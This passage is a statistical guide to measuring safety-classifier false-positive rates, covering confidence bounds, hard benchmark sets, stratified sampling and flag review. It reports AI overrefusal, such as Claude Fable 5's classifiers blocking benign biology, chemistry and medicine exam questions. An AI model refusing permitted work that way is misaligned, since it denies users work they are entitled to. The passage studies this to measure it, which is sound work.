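Statisticians disagree about which method to recommend. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above the nominal 95%. For small samples, they prefer Wilson or Jeffreys. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for how many extra examples Clopper–Pearson requires.

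That advice does not carry over well to very low FPRs. In their main simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, so few were near 0.1%, and they used at most 100 questions per test. Brown and colleagues mainly studied two-sided intervals and warn that one-sided ones behave differently. They also acknowledge that the Jeffreys upper limit is too small when the count is zero, and suggest using the exact limit instead in that case.

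The bounds differ in how often they pass a classifier that should fail. Using the Wilson bound, an evaluator could certify a limit of 0.1% after 2,703 clean examples, but a classifier whose true FPR is 0.1% would pass 6.7% of the time. The Jeffreys bound would need only about 1,920 clean examples, and the same classifier would pass nearly 15% of the time. The exact bound needs 2,995 and would pass it 5% of the time, the most that a claim of 95% confidence allows. If the evaluator chooses the sample size to fit the limit, the exact method requires almost no unnecessary examples, and it is the safest default for a claim that names a confidence level.

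Bowyer and colleagues' Python code for the Wilson and exact intervals computes two-sided intervals. An evaluator who needs a one-sided bound should compute the beta percentile directly.

### The chance that a good classifier passes

A test that is strict enough can still be a bad one if it often fails classifiers that meet the limit. Suppose the true FPR is 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%. The chance of passing, which requires no false alarms in 2,995 examples, is 0.9995^2,995, or 22%. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about 0.0035%, nearly 30 times below the limit.

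A good classifier has a better chance of passing a test that uses a larger sample and allows more false alarms. Statisticians call this chance the test's power. In every row of the table below, a classifier with a true FPR of 0.1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| False alarms allowed | Benign examples | Chance of passing if true FPR is 0.05% | Chance of passing if true FPR is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
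| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 87% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 93% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | 98% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The number of benign examples a developer needs depends heavily on the gap between the classifier's true false-positive rate and the claimed limit. For a limit of 0.1%, a classifier with a true rate of 0.02% has a good chance of passing with about 6,290 examples. At 0.05%, an 82% chance of passing takes about 19,440. At 0.08%, an 80% chance would take roughly 150,000, because 0.08% is hard to distinguish from 0.1%. If the true rate equals the limit, no sample size helps. A developer who expects a rate of 0.05% could realistically promise 0.1% and test about 19,440 examples.

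The evaluator has to fix both the sample size and the allowed number of false alarms before the test starts. An evaluator who plans for 2,995 examples, sees one false alarm and then extends the test to 4,740 gives the classifier a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of passing one whose false-positive rate is too high above 5%.

Having experts confirm that each of 19,440 exchanges is benign takes much more work than running a classifier on them. Reviewing only the exchanges that the classifier flags can reduce that work considerably.

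### Clean results in red-team tests

The same arithmetic applies to the opposite error. Red-team test suites contain prompts meant to elicit harmful output from a model, and developers sometimes cite a run with no harmful output as evidence of safety. Kaur (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 2026) calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful output would still produce a clean run, which she calls the probability of false certification. The formula is again (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the rate of harmful output.

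A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output on a suite of 313 prompts 73% of the time, and on one of 520 prompts 59% of the time. The largest of the eight suites Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, and the model would pass it cleanly 12% of the time. At a harm rate of 1%, however, 299 prompts are enough to reduce the chance of a clean run to 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. Kaur concludes that such suites are informative about common harms but far too small for rare ones. She recommends that developers report the upper bound on the harm rate, which is 0.57% after 520 clean prompts, instead of just saying they saw no harmful output. She assumed the 0.1% and 1% harm rates, so these results show what suites of each size can detect and do not measure any model.

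A clean result is also weak evidence that one system is better than another. A clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, which Kaur describes as barely different from no evidence. A clean test of 2,995 benign exchanges is about 0.22 times as likely at an FPR of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of only about four and a half.

An evaluator needs many more examples to show directly that a new version has half the error rate of an old one than to bound either rate alone. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1% and 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each system. For FPRs of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same calculation gives about 37,000 benign examples for each classifier, if the evaluator tests the two classifiers on separate samples.

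Assuming at most 100,000 independent trials, Kaur finds that even clean results cannot certify harm rates around 0.001%, but this conclusion does not transfer to false positives. Prompts that test for rare harms are scarce and expensive to write, whereas a large developer handles far more than 100,000 benign exchanges. The number of trials available for estimating an FPR therefore depends mostly on how many of those exchanges people can review.

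### Estimating a rate takes more data than proving a limit

A run of 2,995 benign examples with no false positives supports the claim that the FPR is below 0.1%, but the true rate could still be 0.09% or 0.001%. That upper bound is enough for a promise to users, but a developer who wants to forecast how many people a classifier will inconvenience, or to notice when its error rate rises, needs an estimate with a reasonably narrow interval.

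Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, derives a planning rule for this purpose from the normal interval. Half the width of a 95% interval is about 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with 1.96 rounded up to 2. For small rates 1 − *p* is practically one, which leaves 2 × √(*p*/*n*). Let *r* be the relative error that the evaluator will accept, so that *r* = 0.25 means within a quarter of the true value. Setting the half-width equal to *r* × *p* and solving for *n* gives

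*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*² × *p*).

Estimating an FPR of 0.1% to within 25% of its value takes 4 / (0.25² × 0.001) = 64,000 benign examples. That is more than 20 times as many as the smallest test that could show the FPR is at most 0.1%. Estimating it to within 50% takes 16,000 examples, and to within 10% takes 400,000. For an FPR of 0.05%, these sample sizes double.

The normal interval is defensible here because the planned sample should produce many false alarms. At a rate of 0.1%, 64,000 examples produce 64 on average. If exactly 64 occur, the exact interval is 0.077% to 0.128%, close to the planned range of 0.075% to 0.125%. With 16 false alarms in 16,000 examples, the exact interval is 0.057% to 0.162%, which matches the normal interval less closely. Berlin recommends the rule for planning and the Clopper–Pearson interval for reporting.

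Multiplying both sides of the rule by *p* gives an expected number of false alarms of 4/*r*², whatever the rate. Estimating the rate to within 25% requires about 64 expected false alarms, and to within 10% about 400. Iyer's separately derived table for biometric tests gives similar counts at 95% confidence. It lists 103 errors for a relative error of 20% and 386 for 10%, compared with 100 and 400 from Berlin's rule. Iyer also explains that field's "rule of 30", by which about 30 expected errors allow an estimate within 30% at 90% confidence. For a rate of 0.1%, that means 30,000 trials. He cautions against testing until the 30th error appears, because the sample size then depends on chance.

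The planning rule requires a guess at the false-positive rate before the test is run. If an evaluator plans for 0.1% and the true rate is 0.05%, the 64,000 examples will produce about 32 false alarms, and the relative error will be about 35% instead of 25%. A small pilot test or the flag rate from the logs can supply a rough starting value.

Developers of malware detectors faced the same problem a decade ago. In *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, Berlin and Saxe (2016) calculated that testers need about a million harmless files to estimate FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1% to within 50% of the true value. Most of those files are needed only for the low end of the range.

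Small samples tend to make a detector look better than it is. The observed FPR is correct on average over many tests, but when the true rate is low, it is more often too low than too high. With 1,000 benign examples and a true FPR of 0.05%, the observed rate would be zero in 61% of tests and at least 0.1%, twice the true rate, in the rest. When several vendors each run one small test and publish the observed rate, most of them will understate their FPR, even if they all report honestly.

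### Using earlier evidence

The bounds so far use only data from the new test, although the developer may have years of experience with similar classifiers. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst expresses such prior knowledge as a prior distribution over possible rates, then updates it with the new data. A beta distribution is a convenient prior for an error rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) carries as much information as a record of *a* false alarms in *a* + *b* earlier examples. After *x* false alarms in *n* new examples, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*), and its 95th percentile is the upper bound.

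Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that prior knowledge matters most when the count is zero. In one of their examples, an old contrast agent for X-ray imaging caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacted. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk, and few radiologists would take that bound seriously. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with the old agent's average risk and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. Their updated bound was 0.11%.

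They also show that the bound depends on the choice of prior even among "noninformative" priors, which are meant to express no opinion. With no reactions in 167 patients, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an upper bound of about 1.8%. Other noninformative priors give smaller upper bounds, some arbitrarily close to zero.

Their own prior is open to a similar objection. It formally carries only as much information as data from 28 patients, yet it reduced the bound by a factor of 16, mostly because of its shape. The prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), puts more than half of its weight on risks below one in 100 million, a surprising assumption about a new drug when the old one harmed one patient in 670. Its mean and 95th percentile both look reasonable, so a reader who saw only those would not notice the problem. Anyone who uses a Bayesian bound for a safety classifier should publish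 the whole prior and show how the result changes under other priors.

The Bayesian argument is stronger when an error rate is used in another calculation. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) discuss the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her parents wanted to know the chance that she had the disorder, which is the precision of the test. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. The paper shows that precision is 100% if the FPR is zero, but only 4.9% if the FPR is one in 13,000. With the rule-of-three bound as the FPR, it would be 1.8%. Smith and colleagues instead updated a prior based on medical experts' advice. The mean of the updated distribution was an FPR of one in 14,000, which gave a precision of 5.3%.

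An upper bound on the FPR is a cautious figure to promise users, but it makes flags look less trustworthy than they probably are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that this pessimism builds up when an analyst combines several such bounds. A developer who needs to predict precision or a review team's workload should use an average or a full distribution for the FPR, and keep the upper bound for the claim about the FPR.

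For a classifier, the natural prior is the previous version's record. Suppose the old version flagged 10 of 20,000 benign examples and the new one flags none of 1,000. The new test alone gives an upper bound of 0.30%. If the developer counts the old record in full, the bound is 0.075%. If each old example counts a tenth as much as a new one, the bound is 0.10%. The developer could then meet a limit of 0.1% with a third of the usual sample, but only by assuming that the old record still applies.

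Retraining can break that assumption. Berlin notes that it tends to change a model's scores, so the same threshold can produce a different FPR. Berlin also notes that changes in how legitimate users behave shift the FPR even when the model stays the same. Suppose retraining has raised the FPR in the example to 0.2%, and the new test produces the expected two false alarms. The new data alone give an upper bound of 0.63%, which is above the true rate. Counting the old record in full lowers the bound to 0.087%, less than half the true rate. This happens because the 20,000 old examples outweigh the 1,000 new ones, even though only the new ones test the classifier in use.

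The developer has to judge how much to discount the old record, and usually wants the lower number. A small adjustment to the threshold might justify a modest discount. After a change like the August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, which altered both the policy and the model, the earlier record is of little use. Often the developer can avoid the question by running the new classifier on the old benign examples. If the policy is unchanged, the expert labels are still valid. The results are then direct evidence about the new version, provided that nobody used those examples to train or tune it and that current traffic still resembles them. If neither condition is certain, the public claim should rest on the bound from new data alone, with the Bayesian figure and its prior reported alongside.

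## Why a small set of hard prompts cannot support a high-compliance claim

Developers can download ready-made test sets instead of collecting thousands of benign exchanges and having each one checked. The best known are hard sets, which consist of benign prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Even if a classifier flags none of these prompts, the result cannot show that 99.9% of benign requests get through, because most hard sets have too few prompts for that and none of them is a sample of what users send.

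### What hard sets contain

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a safe prompt can resemble an unsafe one. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others ask about violence in video games or for the private details of fictional characters. Every prompt is a single English sentence. The team added 200 unsafe prompts so that a model that answers everything would not get a perfect score. Three team members sorted the models' replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal.

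Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the work in *OR-Bench*. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote about 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five versions that should be harmless but that other models would probably refuse. Three further models voted on whether each version was safe, which left 80,000 prompts. From these, they picked a hard subset of prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. They describe this subset as about 1,000 prompts, but the copy Jordan used has 1,319. They needed this method because a random sample of ordinary prompts produces very few refusals.

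Newer prompt sets are larger or cover a single field. *FalseReject* (2025) has 16,000 prompts in 44 categories, including a human-annotated test set of about 1,100. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group share a task but have different targets, for example a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) builds on OR-Bench to study refusals in criminal-law work.

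The last column of the table gives the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate if a classifier flags none of the prompts, assuming the prompts are independent random draws.

| Set | Benign prompts | Origin | Upper bound after no flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench, benign tier | 47 | Built from protein databases | 6.2% |
| XSTest | 250 | Written by hand | 1.2% |
| FalseReject, test set | about 1,100 | Checked by human annotators | 0.27% |
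| OR-Bench, hard subset | 1,319 | Chosen because models refused them | 0.23% |
| OR-Bench, full set | 80,000 | Written and filtered by models | 0.004% |

None of the labels follows a particular developer's policy, and some are wrong. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that passed their vote are toxic. A perfect classifier would flag those, so an apparent FPR of 1.8% on the full set could consist entirely of correct flags. The toxic share may be higher in the hard subset, because models are most likely to refuse toxic prompts and 1.8% of the full 80,000 is about 1,450, more than the whole subset contains. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a manually filtered selection of 962 OR-Bench prompts, along with 214 of XSTest's 250.

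### Finding failures and comparing versions

Sets of hard prompts are good at locating faults. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the XSTest prompts, but 13 of the 25 about fictional characters' private details. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that use a violent word in a safe setting, such as a game. An engineer can act on either result, and neither would show up in a random sample of a few hundred ordinary requests.

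Small sets of hard prompts are also efficient for comparing versions of a model. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) and 14% without it. About 40 hard prompts per version are enough to detect a drop that large, by the same calculation that gave about 37,000 benign examples per classifier for distinguishing an FPR of 0.1% from 0.05%. Meta removed the system prompt after an early version of the paper and other criticism.

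Matched prompts can show whether a system refuses for the right reason. Weidener and colleagues score each model by its refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus its refusal rate on benign ones, a difference known as Youden's J. Grok 4.20 had the highest score of the 19 models (0.787) but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. The overall rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but they are flag rates on a mixed set in which two thirds of the prompts are borderline or dual-use.

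These comparisons require identical conditions. Weidener and colleagues repeated 36 of their prompts under four other system prompts, and the refusal rates of the three non-Anthropic models varied by 27 to 87 percentage points. A developer who tunes a classifier on a hard set also can no longer use that set as an independent test.

### Too few prompts, from the wrong population

A clean run on XSTest is weak evidence of high compliance, even setting aside where the prompts came from. A classifier with a true FPR of 0.5% on such prompts would flag none of the 250 about 29% of the time, and one with an FPR of 0.1% would flag none about 78% of the time. The result supports a compliance rate of about 98.8%. Supporting a claim of 99.9% would take a clean run on about 3,000 prompts, twelve times as many.

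Adding prompts would fix the small sample size but would not make the prompts representative of a product's traffic. The full OR-Bench would be large enough to support an upper limit of 0.004% on the false-positive rate if its prompts were independent, but they derive from at most 20,000 toxic originals and so are not fully independent. The limit would also apply only to the kind of prompts that OR-Bench's method generates. Nobody has shown that the false-positive rate on those prompts equals the rate on any product's traffic, and Cui and colleagues designed the method to make the two rates differ.

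It is unclear which population the 1.2% bound for XSTest describes. If the classifier flagged none of the 250 prompts and always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, its flag rate on them is exactly zero, with no sampling error. The bound is meaningful only for a wider population from which the 250 could be a random draw, such as all the prompts Röttger's team might have written, and no user cares about that population.

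*PGuard* reports results for the same classifiers on hard sets and on more ordinary prompts, so the two can be compared directly. The ordinary prompts come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and from WildChat. Results for four of the classifiers follow.

| Classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 14.89% | 5.93% | 0.14% | 1.45% |
| NExT-Guard | 18.51% | 16.24% | 0.16% | 5.42% |
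| WildGuard-7B | 1.07% | 8.64% | 0.62% | 5.47% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.65% | 0.30% | 0.24% | 10.32% |

Of the 14 classifiers with figures for both hard and ordinary prompts, YuFeng-XGuard has the lowest average false-positive rate on the two hard sets but ranks twelfth on the ordinary prompts. GradSafe ranks in the middle on the hard sets and has the lowest rate on the ordinary prompts. The rank correlation between the two averages is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 14 classifiers. *PGuard* treats the WildChat prompts as benign, but they come from real conversations and some of the flags may be correct. Even so, a buyer would have learned almost nothing from the hard-set scores about how often these classifiers interrupt ordinary use.

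Papers report these figures differently. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) calls its result on XSTest a "false-positive rate" without qualification. The term is correct for those prompts, but a reader could easily mistake the figure for a rate on traffic. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which checks whether a classifier still works after the model beneath it changes, reports the realised FPR separately from the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the classifier flags. Reporting the two separately is better and takes no extra work.

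### 120 exam questions for Claude Fable 5

A small test from June 2026, published as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, has the same two faults, along with some real findings. An individual tester sent 120 questions to Claude Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The tester sorted the subjects into three bands by how close they come to what the classifiers are supposed to stop.

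| Band | Subjects (blocked out of 15) | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | High-school mathematics (0), philosophy (0), econometrics (0) | 0 of 45 |
| Middle | High-school biology (15), college chemistry (9), college medicine (8) | 32 of 45 |
| Expected to be flagged | Virology (11), computer security (0) | 11 of 30 |
| All | | 43 of 120 |

An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so the blocks probably came from Fable 5's classifiers. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

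The headline false-positive rate of 36% means very little because it is an average over eight subjects that the tester picked and weighted equally. A test of only the easy band would have given 0%, and a test of only high-school biology would have given 100%. The 36% also counts the 11 blocked virology questions as errors, though the policy may well cover them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* report that virology stayed off limits even after Anthropic relaxed the biology rules in August. Without the virology questions, the rate is 32 of 105, or 30%.

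Nobody has reviewed the test. The tester used the first 15 questions in each subject rather than a random sample, and every question had the same unusual format, with an instruction to reply with only a letter. The tester warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time. Anthropic has since done so, and the biology results are out of date.

The middle band is still informative, because a few dozen examples are enough to show that a rate is very high. If a classifier blocks 15 of 15 questions, the 95% lower bound on its block rate for such questions is 82%. For the whole middle band, the rate is 32 of 45, or 71%, with a two-sided exact interval of roughly 56% to 84%.

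The same number of examples can't show that a rate is low. The tester saw no blocks in 45 questions and concluded that "truly benign content" is clean. The upper bound on the block rate after 45 clean examples is 6.4%. A classifier that blocked one mathematics or philosophy question in 20 would still block none of the 45 about 10% of the time. For computer security questions, the upper bound is 18%.

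### Weighting the strata by their share of traffic

The bands can serve as strata, parts of the traffic that an evaluator samples and measures separately. Averaging them with equal weights was the mistake. For a rate on real traffic, each stratum needs a weight equal to its share of all benign traffic. With *W*ₕ as the share of stratum *h* and *p̂*ₕ as its observed FPR, the stratified estimate is

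FPR = *W*₁ × *p̂*₁ + *W*₂ × *p̂*₂ + …,

with one term for each stratum. If the evaluator draws *n*ₕ independent random examples from stratum *h*, whose true rate is *p*ₕ, the variance of the estimate is

*W*₁² × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂² × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ + …,

and its square root is the standard error.

Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of Fable 5's benign traffic in June resembled the middle band and 97% resembled the easy one. The estimated FPR is then 0.03 × 71.1% + 0.97 × 0%, or 2.1%. It would be 0.7% if the middle band's share were 1%, and 7.1% if the share were 10%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on that share, which can't be calculated from the exam questions, though the developer could get it from its logs.

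Putting the observed rates into the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points and a normal interval of 1.7% to 2.5%. That interval is far too narrow because the easy stratum had no blocks and so adds nothing to the estimated variance. A better calculation uses the easy stratum's upper bound of 6.4%, which contributes 0.97 × 6.4%, or 6.2 percentage points. Adding the middle stratum's 2.1 points gives an upper figure of about 8%, so the easy stratum accounts for the whole increase from 2.1%. This figure is rough because it treats the middle stratum's observed rate as exact. Using a 97.5% upper bound for both strata gives about 10%.

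The variance formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of examples among the strata. The variance is smallest when each stratum's sample is proportional to

*W*ₕ × √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)),

a rule known as Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. A stratum deserves more examples if it makes up more of the traffic or if its outcomes are less predictable. If examples from one stratum cost more to review, its share is divided by the square root of the cost, so questions that cost four times as much get half as many examples as the rule would otherwise give them.

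With 10,000 examples and assumed rates of 0.05% in the easy stratum and 70% in the middle one, the rule assigns about 6,100 examples to the easy stratum and 3,900 to the middle one. The standard error is then 0.035 percentage points. A simple random sample of 10,000 exchanges would include only about 300 from the middle stratum and have a standard error of 0.145 percentage points. It would have to be almost 17 times as large to match the stratified design's standard error.

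Stratifying helps less at the rates developers now claim. If the sensitive 3% of traffic has an FPR of 2% and the rest, the easy stratum, has an FPR of 0.01%, the overall rate is 0.07%. Stratifying then reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of only about 3.6. The best allocation puts 70% of the examples in the easy stratum, even though it produces just one in seven of the false alarms, because a small error in its estimated FPR applies to nearly all of the traffic.

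The rule needs a guess at each stratum's rate before the test. An evaluator who guesses zero because the observed rate was zero will give that stratum no further examples, which is the worst choice here. A cautious guess above zero avoids this. Stratifying doesn't remove the minimum sample size. To support an overall limit of 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 2,905 examples without a false alarm from the easy 97% of traffic, even if the other 3% never produced a false alarm.

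### Whether passing a harder set proves more

A developer might reply that a hard set tests the worst case. If a classifier flags none of the prompts it is most likely to misclassify, it should do at least as well on requests for recipes and holiday plans. Using a hard set would then be conservative, and 250 hard prompts might provide as much evidence as several thousand easy ones.

The overall FPR is a weighted average of the rates in the strata, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If no part of the traffic has a higher FPR than the hard set, then an upper bound for the hard set is also an upper bound for the traffic. But that condition requires the hard set to cover every way the classifier fails, and the available evidence suggests it doesn't.

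A classifier can block supposedly harder prompts less often than easier ones. In the MMLU test, Fable 5 blocked virology less often than high-school biology. YuFeng-XGuard flagged 0.30% of OR-Bench, a hard set, and 10.32% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, though some of the WildChat flags may be correct. Hard sets consist of prompts that look difficult to people or that defeated other models, so they can miss the prompts a particular classifier wrongly blocks. XSTest mostly tests whether a system overreacts to words such as "kill" and contains almost no biology, so a classifier for biological weapons could pass it without a single flag and still block every question about cell division. XSTest also contains no long documents, computer code or languages other than English.

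Coverage is hard to check even within one subject. The MMLU tester saw no blocks in 15 computer security questions and suggested that the cybersecurity classifier might be far better calibrated than the biology one. But Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI's questions were presumably closer to practical work. Some of those refusals may have been correct under the policy, but nothing in the results on the 15 textbook questions suggested that they would occur.

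Even with perfect coverage, the size of the set limits the claim. A run of 250 hard prompts with no false alarms bounds the false-positive rate at 1.2% on the hard set, and therefore on ordinary traffic. That is twelve times the 0.1% that a 99.9% claim allows. To get a lower bound for traffic from the same run, the developer would have to know how much harder the hard set is. If hard prompts caused false alarms ten times as often as ordinary traffic, the 1.2% bound on the hard set would become 0.12% on traffic.

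That ratio differs greatly between classifiers. In *PGuard*'s results, GradSafe's average rate on the hard sets is about 13 times its average on the ordinary prompts, while YuFeng-XGuard's is about three quarters of its ordinary average. A developer therefore can't use another classifier's ratio. Measuring the ratio for their own classifier would require its FPR on ordinary traffic, which the hard set was supposed to replace.

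### What an overall rate can hide

Hard sets differ from real traffic, which also limits what critics can conclude from them. In Jordan's test, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. If prompts like those make up one in 1,000 benign requests, they add only 0.017 percentage points to the overall FPR, and a claim of 0.05% could still be true. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). If every session were a single question, the 71% block rate on MMLU questions in biology, chemistry and medicine would be compatible with that statement as long as those subjects made up less than 7% of sessions.

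A critic who knows the stratum's share of benign traffic can calculate a lower bound on the overall FPR by multiplying that share by the stratum's FPR. The other strata can only add to this amount. If biology, chemistry and medicine had made up 10% of those one-question sessions, a block rate of 71% would have implied an overall rate of at least 7.1%, contradicting the 5% figure.

The overall FPR can be very low even when the rate for one group is much higher, as with the biology users in the earlier example of a million exchanges. If all users are equally active, an overall FPR of 0.05% could mean that the classifier blocks every request from one user in 2,000 and none from anyone else. In a service with ten million users, 5,000 people would then be unable to use it.

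An average can hide how much safeguards affect a model's score on a particular test, as Fable 5's results show. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored the model twice, once substituting a weaker model's answers for refusals and once counting every refusal as a failure. The overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

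NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collects user complaints from early July, including one from a physician who had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. We can't estimate the false-positive rate from such complaints, because people whose questions go through have no reason to post about it, but they are useful for choosing which strata to measure.

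The affected users may not share a topic. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* reports that small language models refuse more benign requests when the prompt sets a legal context. It also cites a similar effect in cybersecurity, where stating that the user has authorization made refusals more common. These are the models' own refusals, not classifier flags. If classifiers behave the same way, explaining their work would get professionals more false positives, and a test set of questions without that context would miss them.

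To promise a particular group a limit on false positives, the developer needs as many clean examples from that group as it would need to promise the same limit for all traffic, however small the group's share. The developer should name the groups before looking at the flags, since it could otherwise leave out the ones with bad results. To find groups that nobody thought of, it can sample users instead of exchanges and report the share of users who had more than, say, one in ten of their benign requests flagged.

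## Measuring from flagged production traffic

A developer can measure an FPR from its own traffic without labelling thousands of benign exchanges. It counts every flag over some period, has experts review a random sample of the flags, and multiplies the flag rate by the share of the sample they judge benign. The product is approximately the FPR when harmful exchanges are a negligible share of traffic.

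Reviewing only flagged exchanges saves work because an exchange the classifier didn't flag can't be a false positive. A reviewer of random traffic would spend nearly all their time on unflagged exchanges.

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000,000 exchanges in a month and flags 5,000 of them, a flag rate of 0.05%. Experts review 400 randomly chosen flags and judge 340 of them, or 85%, benign. The estimated FPR is 0.05% × 0.85 = 0.0425%, or about 4,250 false alarms that month. The 95% interval for the benign share runs from about 81% to 88%, so the FPR lies between about 0.041% and 0.044%.

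That range applies to the ten million exchanges already handled. An estimate for future traffic of the same kind must also account for chance variation in the number of flags, since another month might have brought 4,900 or 5,100. This widens the range slightly, to between 0.040% and 0.045%.

By Berlin's planning rule, estimating the same rate to within 10% of its true value from random traffic would take about 940,000 reviews (4 / (0.1² × 0.000425)). At five minutes per review, that is about 78,000 hours of expert time. Reviewing the 400 flags takes 33 hours and gives an estimate with about half the margin of error.

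### How many reviews, and how much traffic

Let *F* be the number of flags, *n* the number reviewed and *b* the benign share. The relative error *r*, which is half the width of the 95% interval divided by the estimate, follows approximately from

*r*² = 4 × [1/*F* + (1 − *b*)/(*b* × *n*)].

The first term in the brackets depends on how much traffic the classifier has processed, and the second on how many flags the experts have reviewed. With 5,000 flags, 400 reviews and a benign share of 85%, *r* is about 5%. The table gives the number of reviews needed to reduce the error from the second term alone to a given level.

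| Benign share of flags | Reviews for an error of 10% | Reviews for an error of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 71 | 282 |
| 50% | 400 | 1,600 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 5% | 7,600 | 30,400 |

When most flags are wrong, as they tend to be where harm is rare, a few hundred reviews are plenty to estimate the false-positive rate. A classifier whose flags are usually right needs more reviews, because few of its flags are false alarms.

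Reviewing every flagged exchange can't make up for a lack of traffic. Suppose a smaller developer's classifier has processed 100,000 exchanges and flagged 50. Experts review all 50 and judge 43 benign, so the observed FPR is 0.043%. The review adds no sampling error, but the 95% range for the underlying rate still runs from 0.031% to 0.058% because there are only 43 false alarms. Flater's point about precision, that a larger sample doesn't help unless it contains more positives, also applies here.

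To estimate the false-positive rate to within a tenth of its true value, this developer would need about 400 false alarms, which would take about 930,000 exchanges to collect. Random labelling would need about as many exchanges, but experts would have to label all of them, whereas in flag review they read only about 465.

### Reviewing a random sample of flags

Many teams already read flags for other reasons, but their verdicts can give a biased estimate of the share of flags that are benign. A team that hunts for abuse reads the highest-scoring flags first, where harmful exchanges are probably most common, so the benign share it finds will be too low. An estimate from user appeals is likely to be too high, because people with something to hide have less reason to appeal.

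Some review queues are sorted to put likely false alarms first. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied monitors that watch AI agents carry out tasks. Across four combinations of monitor and test data, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were false. The monitors' own scores did not separate false alarms from real ones, so the team trained a model to rank alarms by how likely each was to be false. When only 5% of the alarms could be reviewed, their method found a third more false alarms than the best existing method they tested. Ranking alarms this way helps clear a backlog, but the benign share at the top of the queue would overstate the FPR.

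A developer can still use a ranking if they know how likely each flag was to be selected for review. Suppose the ranking puts 500 of the 5,000 flags in a "probably false" group, and experts review 200 flags from that group and 200 from the other 4,500. They judge 196 of the first 200 benign and 167 of the second 200. Pooling the two samples gives a benign share of 91%. Weighting each group by its size gives the correct estimate, (500 × 0.98 + 4,500 × 0.835) / 5,000, or 85%.

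### What the experts add to the flag rate

The developer in the first example could claim an FPR below 0.1% without reviewing any flags, because the FPR can be only slightly higher than the flag rate, and the 95% upper bound on the flag rate is 0.051%. The smaller developer could make the same claim, because 50 flags in 100,000 exchanges give an upper bound of 0.063%. In both cases, expert review refines the estimate from "at most about 0.05%" to "about 0.04%".

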